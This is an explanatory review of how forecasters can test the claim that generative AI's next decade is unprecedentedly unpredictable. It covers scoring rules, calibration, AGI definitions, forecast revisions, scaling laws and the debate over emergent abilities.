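# Is the Next Decade of Generative AI Unpredictable in an Unprecedented Way? How Forecasters Assess the Claim

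## Generative AI, and how forecasts about it are made and scored

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code from patterns in a very large collection of examples. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Its abilities have grown so fast since then that many people now believe nobody can foresee what it will be able to do in ten years, and that no earlier technology was so hard to foresee. This claim is at least partly testable, because people have published forecasts about AI for decades, the dates for some of them have passed, and a meteorologist worked out in 1950 how to score a stated probability against what happened.

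### How a generative model works

The debate centres on language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each fragment (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write, the software repeatedly picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Image generators are also functions that developers fit to examples, though many of them work by starting from random noise and removing it in steps.

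*Training* means fitting the function. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. A training program runs the model on a passage of existing text and checks what probability, p, the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The error on that fragment is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p, which is 0 if p is 1, about 0.7 if p is 0.5, and about 2.3 if p is 0.1. The *loss* is the average of these errors over a large amount of text. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result.

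Abilities such as translating Portuguese or finding a bug in a program are by-products of reducing the loss, the number developers minimise in training. Nobody programs them in directly. Much of the argument about predictability starts from the gap between the loss and the abilities users care about.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Language models drafted this review from the research organisation RAND, and its authors checked it. Forecasters rely on compute because it depends on chips and budgets, and because researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate loss to compute, model size and data.

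Researchers score AI systems on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks, because an employer can't judge from a low loss whether a model can do the accounts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 44% in 2020. By 2024 several models scored above 86%, compared with roughly 90% for human experts, and researchers could hardly use the exam to tell the best models apart any more. Test questions also leak into training data, and developers tune their models towards well-known tests, so a rising score can overstate the rise in ability. Two newer measures are meant to stay informative for longer. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale.

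By late 2026 the leading models can work as *agents*, running programs, reading the results and continuing through long tasks without human direction. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work unassisted for days on jobs that span several occupations, and it produces mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Reliability is the weak point. The length of job GPT-6 Astra can manage alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. An AI system in charge of a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without judgement and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

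### Who makes the forecasts

Forecasts about AI come as probabilities (a 30% chance that something happens by 2030), as intervals (a range of years with, say, an 80% chance of containing the answer) or as single dates with no probability attached. The form depends a good deal on who makes the forecast.

Survey organisers ask AI researchers, sometimes thousands of them, how likely a milestone is to be reached by a given year, or by what year it has a 50% chance of being reached, and report the median answer. The respondents know the technology, but few have any record as forecasters, and their answers change a lot with the wording of the question.

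*Superforecasters* are people who proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that settled within months. They state probabilities, but they usually lack the technical background. It is unclear whether their skill carries over to distant questions about AI. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that assuming "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for short-term questions but may be a bad one over decades, and that nobody gets to practise on questions that take decades to settle. Forecasts also depend on which superforecasters are asked. Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expected more change from AI than the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited for its tournament on existential risk.

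Online crowds are larger and less selective. Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus, and the site combines the forecasts. In late October 2025 the crowd's forecasts took all three forms. The estimate for the question in Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, was a date, 17 October 2027. The estimate for a more demanding "general AI" was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. The crowd also gave a 1% chance that a major laboratory would claim during 2025 to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). By early December 2026 the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, based on forecasts from about 1,900 people, had moved to 15 April 2030.

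The price in a prediction market can be read as a probability. If a contract pays one dollar if an event happens, and traders will pay 30 cents for it, the market's probability is about 30%. This works poorly for distant events. Sarma and colleagues note that a bettor's money is tied up until the question settles, and that a wealthy trader with a stake in AI companies can move the price when few others are trading. Sempere adds that people have little reason to bet on a future of unimaginable wealth, because they would collect their winnings when money mattered least.

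Some forecasters use mathematical models. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute might match a human brain, projected when developers could afford it, and produced a range of dates with a median around 2050. Readers can inspect the model's assumptions, though modest changes to some of them shift the result by decades.

Company leaders mostly predict dates without giving a probability. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives said they were 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal system by the end of the year. Company leaders have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also use their predictions to raise money.

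### Calibration and the two common scores

A single forecast is hard to judge from its outcome. If someone gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in ten. Many forecasts together are easier to judge. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on.

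In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau sorted one forecaster's 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. When the forecaster gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Because this error runs in one direction, readers who know about it can adjust for it, as Brier recommended.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who says "30%" every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call the missing quality *sharpness*, which is how concentrated a forecast is on particular outcomes. They describe the aim of forecasting as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

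Scores combine the two qualities in one number. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

- Brier score = (p − y)²
- logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

The Brier score and the log score are both penalties, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that some AI system will pass a certain professional exam this year, and one does. The Brier score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and the log score is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. If no system had passed, the Brier score would have been 0.01 and the log score about 0.1.

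| Probability given to an event that then happens | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0% | 1.00 | infinite |

The log penalty uses the same formula as a language model's training loss. If a model gave a 10% probability to the fragment of text that came next, its penalty is 2.3, the same as for a person who gave a 10% probability to an event that happened.

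Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p = q. The second does not depend on p. If q is the true chance, the second term is the penalty that even a perfectly informed forecaster should expect, and it is largest, at 0.25, for a coin toss. A more natural-looking penalty, the absolute difference between p and y, would not encourage honest forecasts, because a forecaster who believed the chance was 30% would do best to report zero.

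The choice between proper rules still matters. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that two such rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. They also note that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score while Metaculus uses the logarithmic one, so the two sites' raw scores are not comparable. The continuous ranked probability score is the usual tool for a forecast that spreads probability over many possible dates. It adds up the Brier scores for "it will have happened by then" across every possible cut-off date. For a single date with no spread, it is the number of years by which the date was wrong.

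### Baselines and skill

Is a Brier score of 0.15 good? That depends on how hard the questions were, so forecasters compare it with a *baseline forecast*, a simple rule that takes no insight. In weather forecasting the usual baseline is the long-run frequency of rain. For AI it might be "no change" or "the benchmark score keeps rising at last year's rate". The *skill score* expresses the comparison:

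skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that only match the baseline, and negative for worse ones. In a small example in Brier's paper, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30%, the share of those ten occasions on which it rained, scored 0.42. The skill is therefore 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. Brier counted the error on "rain" and on "no rain" separately, so both scores are double what today's formula gives, but this doesn't change their ratio. The baseline was demanding, since nobody could have known the 30% beforehand.

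Comparing raw scores across different sets of questions can make a less skilled forecaster look better. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.15 on questions where the baseline scores 0.25, and another scores 0.05 on questions where the baseline also scores 0.05. Lower is better, so the second has the better raw score, but shows no skill because the baseline does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery warn against confusing how predictable the events are with how good the forecaster is, which matters for any claim that people foresaw earlier technologies better than they foresee AI.

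"No change" is a harder baseline to beat than it looks. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. If one forecaster says 2% every year, another says 0%, and the catastrophe comes in year 50, the second forecaster has the better record for the first 49 years. After year 50, their Brier totals are nearly tied at 0.98 and 1.00, while their log totals are about 4.9 and infinity. A good record from quiet years is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can see a break coming, and how much the break counts against the forecaster who said 0% depends on the scoring rule.

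### Resolution rules, and why AGI makes a poor question

Somebody has to decide whether y is 1 or 0 before any of this arithmetic can begin. A forecasting question's *resolution rule* fixes in advance what evidence will settle it. One easy-to-check milestone in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* requires a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as the typical clothing-shop employee.

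Even a question about a benchmark score can be ambiguous. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. The answer to "Will GPT-6 Astra score above 90%?" therefore depends on the software, which the question's author may not have thought to specify. A forecaster who said 10% would get a Brier score of 0.01 with the standard software and 0.81 with the other.

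With AGI the trouble is far worse, because the definitions disagree about what to measure.

- OpenAI's charter speaks of systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.
- The large surveys of researchers ask about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and on their scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.
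- For François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills, so performance on familiar work hardly counts.
- "Transformative AI", a neighbouring term from the funder Holden Karnofsky, requires a change in society at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against five families of AGI definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It held only under the family based on task performance and failed under three others. Under the economic family, it couldn't be judged without data on whether AI was replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but it is clear from the definitions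 that they lead to different answers.

The effect on forecasts is large. In the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median year was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two milestones that a casual reader would take to be nearly the same. Some of the disagreement between professions has a similar source. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 usually means that such a system will exist somewhere, while an economist who sees no major effect on jobs before 2045 is talking about its spread through the economy, so both could be right.

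In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. As the AGI Society observed, neither named a definition or a test, so their claims came with no rule for judging them. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied, according to Huxiu, that AGI no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual idea. The companies had replaced a contract clause that depended on AGI with a fixed term.

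Forecasting sites write long rules to define what they are asking about. The Metaculus question on general AI requires, among other things, that a single system pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges are actively trying to expose the machine. Such rules make the question possible to settle, but the target is narrower than what most people mean by AGI, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the crowd's dates earlier. Sempere favours asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers, though this means more work for the question writers and some tedium for the forecasters. Where a forecast comes with no definition, the most reasonable default is the economic one, AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. Better wording will not remove all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same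 organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

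## What "unpredictable" and "unprecedented" would have to mean

Agreed definitions of AGI would settle only part of the argument, because "unpredictable" is also vague. People use it for at least four problems: forecasts that keep missing in the same direction, forecasts that miss in all directions, forecasts that keep changing, and events that nobody forecast. A simple correction can fix only the first problem, and only if the pattern lasts.

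### Bias and spread

*Bias* is the average error in one direction. *Spread* is the scatter of errors that remains after subtracting the bias.

Forecaster A follows one technology and forecaster B follows another. Each predicts, once a year, how well their technology will perform a year later. Performance of this sort tends to grow by multiples, so it makes sense to measure the errors on a logarithmic scale:

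error = log₁₀(actual ÷ forecast)

An error of 0 is a perfect forecast, 0.3 means that the outcome was twice the forecast, and 1 means that it was ten times the forecast. A's errors average 0.3, with a standard deviation (their typical distance from their own average) of 0.1. B's errors average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean squared error, a common overall measure, splits exactly into two parts:

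mean squared error = bias² + spread²

| | A | A, with bias removed | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (bias) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation (spread) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Where 95% of outcomes fall, if the forecast is 100 | 127 to 313 | 64 to 157 | 10 to 955 |

A's record looks worse. If the errors follow a bell curve, the outcome exceeds A's forecast in all but about one year in 740, while B's errors cancel out. But anyone who notices the pattern can double A's forecasts and make them very accurate, and no similar correction works for B's. A's subject is therefore the more predictable of the two, even though A was surprised almost every year.

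Forecaster A is the kind people describe when they complain that experts keep underestimating AI. Bowman (2023), for instance, observed in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that experts had often predicted less progress than language models went on to make.

A bad record only puts an upper limit on how unpredictable the subject is, because a better forecaster's errors might have scattered less than B's. Correcting A's forecasts works only if the bias is steady. If it is, adjusting each forecast by the previous year's error alone reduces A's mean squared error from 0.10 to about 0.02. But with a ten-year lead time, it takes ten years to observe even one error, and the bias in one-year forecasts may be a poor guide to the bias in ten-year ones. For someone planning a decade ahead, a bias of unknown size is about as troublesome as spread.

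### Forecasts that keep changing

Forecast dates for AGI have changed a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and the median for full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his forecast later, from about 2027 to about 2030.

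Even good forecasts change as new information arrives. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p and uses new information well, the squares of all later changes in that probability should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known. Starting from 50%, that average is 0.25, whether the forecast reaches the answer in one jump or in hundreds of small steps. A larger total, averaged over many questions, is a sign of overreaction.

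The direction of the changes should also be impossible to predict. A forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year ought to name it now. A long run of changes in one direction therefore suggests a bias toward slow updating. It can't prove bias on a single question, since a run of real breakthroughs would produce the same pattern.

Large revisions do tell us something about the older forecasts. If forecasters use information well and state their average expected date, then on average

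squared error of the old forecast = squared revision since then + squared error of the new forecast

So when forecasters revise a date by decades, the old forecast was probably off by decades, and this is visible before the event happens. The revision doesn't mean the new forecast is any better.

### Outcomes that nobody asked about

A scoring rule measures the accuracy of probabilities assigned to specific questions, so it can't account for developments nobody thought to ask about. A forecasting site can therefore have excellent scores for a year even if none of its questions covered that year's most important development.

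Sempere suspects that the correct hypothesis about AI is often missing from the set that forecasters consider. His example is the rise of large language models, which observers generally failed to predict, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for years. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that even an existing model can have an ability that stays unknown until somebody happens to type the input that brings it out.

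This kind of unpredictability is hard to measure, but a panel could do it by listing the ten most important developments of each year and counting how many had appeared in anyone's forecasting questions a year earlier. Historians could do something similar for aviation or computing, using magazines and government reports in place of forecasting sites.

### What "unprecedented" adds

To call generative AI's unpredictability "unprecedented" is to compare it with that of earlier technologies. The most useful version of the claim is that forecasts of generative AI have a larger spread than forecasts of any earlier technology did at the same lead time and on comparable questions.

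The lead time has to match because errors build up. Almost anything looks unpredictable at ten years when compared with something else at one year. If a technology's yearly growth departs from the forecast at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a base-10 log scale, the standard deviation after ten years is 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63, which is a factor of roughly 4. If the forecaster instead has the growth rate wrong by 0.2 every year, the error after ten years is 2.0, a factor of 100.

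The questions have to be comparable because their subject can affect accuracy more than the lead time does. Sempere cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years out. He also cites a later study in which experts forecast slow-moving variables in world politics 25 years ahead and got a respectable Brier score of 0.07. Comparing forecasts of AI benchmark scores with forecasts of, say, household car ownership would not separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the type of question.

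"Any earlier technology" also means that AI must be harder to forecast than the hardest earlier case, not just the average one. A small difference would mean little, because if AI and nine earlier technologies were all equally hard to forecast, AI would still have a one in ten chance of appearing the hardest.

Much of what people offer as proof of unprecedented unpredictability, including surprising events, is evidence of something else. Communications of the ACM's *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2025) opens with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose low-cost R1 model surprised the industry and wiped nearly $600 billion off NVIDIA's market value. Investors were badly wrong, but this is only one case. Someone who gives a 5% chance to each of 40 events should expect two of them to happen. To learn anything about spread, we would also have to count the AI developments that arrived more or less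 as people expected, which rarely make headlines.

Fast change doesn't imply unpredictability either. A quantity that doubles every year without fail grows about a thousandfold in a decade and is still predictable. Speed can even make a technology look harder to forecast than it is. If a technology improves tenfold a year and a forecast of it is too low by a factor of ten, it reached the forecast level one year early. If another improves by 26% a year and a forecast of it is too low by a factor of two, it reached the forecast level about three years early. The error for the faster technology is five times as large in level but only a third as large in timing. Anyone who claims a record spread should say whether they mean errors in level or in timing.

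As for large impact, an asteroid on a well-measured orbit could destroy a city on a date that astronomers had known for years.

Novelty is the property most easily mistaken for unprecedented unpredictability. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told a London audience that AI differs fundamentally from every earlier invention, including the printing press and nuclear weapons, because it is the first tool that can make decisions by itself (Fortune, 2023). If he is right, AI is unprecedented in kind, but it takes a further argument to show that forecasts of it will miss by more than forecasts of earlier inventions did.

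### The argument as five premises

The popular claim is rarely set out in full. A reasonable reconstruction has five premises.

1. *Nobody can read a model's abilities off from its training.* Developers could refute this by publishing, before they train a model, the scores they expect on many specific tasks, and then landing close. Accurate forecasts of the loss would not be enough, because the premise concerns abilities.

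2. *Trends in AI progress do not hold for ten years.* The evidence against this would be a trend line, fitted to data up to some year, that was still close to the truth a decade later. For many measures of ability it is too early to check. METR's time-horizon data, for example, begin in 2019. The record for training compute is longer, but compute is an input.

3. *Forecasters have done badly with AI.* Scores that beat simple baselines would count against this. So would a record of errors that ran mostly one way by a steady amount, since people could correct for them.

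4. *Forecasters did better with earlier technologies.* To refute this, someone would have to collect ten-year forecasts of aircraft, computers or the internet, score them by the same rules, and find errors as widely scattered as those about AI. The collection would need to include the forgotten forecasts, because people mostly reprint the famous hits and the famous blunders. The philosopher Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, calls our record with disruptive technological events "abysmal". If so, this premise is in trouble, though a one-word verdict needs numbers behind it.

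5. *A new mechanism makes past cases a poor guide.* The usual candidate is AI that does AI research, a feedback loop that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made famous in 1993. It would count against the premise if AI systems took over more and more of the research while progress stayed on its old trend. A speed-up alone would not be enough to support it. If automation reliably doubled the pace of progress, forecasters could double their growth rates and carry on. The mechanism has to make the outcomes scatter more widely.

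The premises about training, trends and track record support only "unpredictable". Someone could accept all of them and still believe that radio was just as hard to foresee in 1900. The claim that the unpredictability is "unprecedented" needs either evidence that earlier technologies were forecast more accurately or a mechanism that makes generative AI hard to predict in a way they were not.

Anyone who relies heavily on a new mechanism to argue that AI is unpredictable has to give up much of the support from forecasters' track record. If the past is a poor guide to AI, then forecasters' past failures are also a poor guide to how they will do over the next ten years.

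There may also be too few old forecasts to score. The comparison with earlier technologies would then be unproven rather than false, and the popular claim would depend almost entirely on the new mechanism.

### Three positions

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is the best-known proponent of the view that AI is unusually unpredictable. In a 2026 interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*, he compared prediction to looking into fog, where the next year or two are clear but beyond that "you have no idea". His evidence was that nobody ten years earlier would have predicted the present, and he concluded that "whatever happens 10 years in the future is something we can't predict now".

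Hinton describes the fog as covering the future in general. He thinks AI is special because people are building things more intelligent than themselves, and "We've never been in that situation before", he said in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). In One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he said, "Nobody even knows how to think about what's gonna happen." That is a worry about outcomes that nobody has thought of. His dates have been fairly steady. In December 2024 he put a 50% chance on smarter-than-human AI arriving in 4 to 19 years, and said that his guess a year earlier had been 5 to 20, which covers the same calendar years, 2028 to 2043.

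Others think that AI can be predicted from trends. Sarma and colleagues name METR and Epoch AI as organisations that track measures such as compute, benchmark scores and time horizons, and extrapolate from them. Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, wrote that language models "predictably get more capable with increasing investment". He added that the precision of these predictions is "unusual in the history of software", which is nearly the opposite of the popular claim. But he was referring to coarse overall measures, and wrote that a laboratory that pays for a larger model is buying a mystery box as far as specific skills are concerned. Extrapolation also assumes continuity, so forecasters who rely on it get no warning of a breakthrough or a plateau.

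The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is no less predictable than other general technologies. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They think normal technologies can still be hard to foresee, and write in their newsletter of the same name that unpredictable effects on society "have been a hallmark of powerful technologies", from cars to social media. They consider AI's capabilities easier to predict than its social effects, which they call "anyone's guess" three to five years ahead. They would therefore accept much of the case that AI is unpredictable, but not that this is unprecedented.

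Hinton and the trend-followers directly disagree only about capabilities many years out, and testing the trends over ten years could show which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly talking about society, so their view could hold even if benchmark scores were perfectly predictable. They also say that trying to predict electricity or computers at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution would have been futile. But electric power reached factories about a century after the first steam-driven mills, so we can learn little from this example about what a careful observer could have foreseen a decade ahead.

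## Why training results are predictable and particular abilities often are not

Developers commit many millions of dollars to a training run before they know what the model will be able to do. They accept the risk partly because they can forecast one result of the run, the loss, with some confidence. The premise that nobody can infer a model's abilities from its training concerns the next step, which is predicting specific abilities from the loss.

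### Scaling laws

Researchers fit a scaling law to the losses of small models so that they can predict the loss of a larger one. The most widely used form, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from the small models. The terms with N and D are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since even a perfect model could not predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next.

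Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the result for the best possible split. The part of the loss above E falls as a power of compute, C:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

If α and β are both 0.3, for example, γ is 0.15. Ten times as much compute reduces the loss above E by 29%, and a hundred times as much halves it. A graph of the loss above E against compute, with both axes logarithmic, is a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate.

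The best-known successful prediction is of GPT-4's loss. According to Bowman, OpenAI predicted it accurately from small models that together used about 0.1% of the resources the final model needed. Each small model used at most that much, so the extrapolation covered at least a factor of about a thousand.

Such predictions sometimes fail. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, and by then several laboratories had trained large models on too little text. Lourie and colleagues trace much of the unreliability of small experiments to poor tuning. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They fitted that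 law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and it still held at 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit. But when they repeated the fit on different samples and extended the curves much further, the results diverged, because small models contain little information about E.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that the loss of large generative models is predictable but their specific abilities, inputs and outputs are not. Their clearest example was three-digit addition by GPT-3 models of different sizes. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on the MMLU exam, where guessing earns 25%. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full version,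 with 280 billion, scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's particular abilities to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average. A model's loss is an average over all its training text. Three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from very bad to good at them with hardly any visible effect on the loss.

Bowman wrote in 2023 that a model often fails consistently at some task while another model, trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale, does it well. On the 202 tasks he discusses from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that many researchers contributed to, performance generally rose with scale, but on individual tasks it might rise gradually, rise abruptly, stay level, fall or fluctuate. This variation is the reason for his remark about the mystery box.

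Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the sudden cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size with a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, which neither the earlier flat trend nor the developers' explanation had suggested would happen.

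The same ability can appear at different scales in different models, however. Wei and colleagues describe how training on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and much larger ones better. Other researchers soon used the same method to improve smaller models of a different design.

### How much of the jump comes from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. If only a completely correct answer counts, then

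chance of success = pⁿ

| Accuracy on each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

A model family whose accuracy per step rises from 50% to 90% to 99% will therefore go from 0.1% to 35% to 90% on a ten-step task. Someone who saw only the final scores might think the ability had appeared suddenly. The same reasoning makes GPT-3's addition results less surprising. If every answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Accuracy per digit would still rise steeply, but the rise would start well before the overall success rate increased much.

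Multiple-choice scores can jump for a different reason. The model gets full credit as soon as the right option has the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on the longer answers jumped as the models grew when only perfect answers counted, but improved smoothly when the team counted the wrong digits in the same outputs. They also gave the models many more problems and found that even the smallest did better than chance. A short test can miss this, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on 100 questions about nine times out of ten. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had labelled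 emergent appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none. The team also produced seemingly emergent abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

This is a convincing explanation of the shape of many curves, but it helps much less in predicting what the next model will do, because users mostly care about the whole task. A ten-line program with one fatal error doesn't run, even if the other nine lines are correct.

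Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete at best. They noted that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit. They also measured the loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance, but this didn't tell them at what scale the scores would start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have them. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some discontinuities remain under smoother scores. For instance, training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers can end up in two distinct clusters of performance. In such cases the result depends partly on luck, which a better scoring formula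 would not remove.

Multiplying the accuracies of successive steps also magnifies a forecaster's errors. Suppose a developer predicts an accuracy of 0.90 per step, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92. The chance of completing ten steps could then be anywhere from 28% to 43%. For a job of 100 steps, an uncertainty of only half a percentage point either side of 0.99 gives a range from 22% to 61%. In real jobs, an agent that checks its work can recover from a mistake, and a bad decision at the start can ruin everything after it, so the forecaster would also need to know how errors depend on one another.

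### Attempts to predict benchmark scores

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that smoother scoring alone does not make particular abilities predictable. They measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute, across five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They first used the probability that a model gave to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the wrong options listed in the question, as a multiple-choice score must.

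Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40% will answer correctly if the other three have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has 60%. The probabilities of wrong options can vary by orders of magnitude between models that give the right one the same probability, and these fluctuations do not cancel out when researchers average over many questions. The Brier score, which had made jumps disappear in the 2023 experiments, did not restore predictability, so even a smooth curve can be hard to predict.

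Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had more success by predicting abilities from other abilities. They collected the standard benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families. Three measures that combined these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation in them, and one of the three, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. They then used 47 weaker models to fit S-shaped curves relating these measures to performance on harder tasks, and tested the curves on 30 stronger models.

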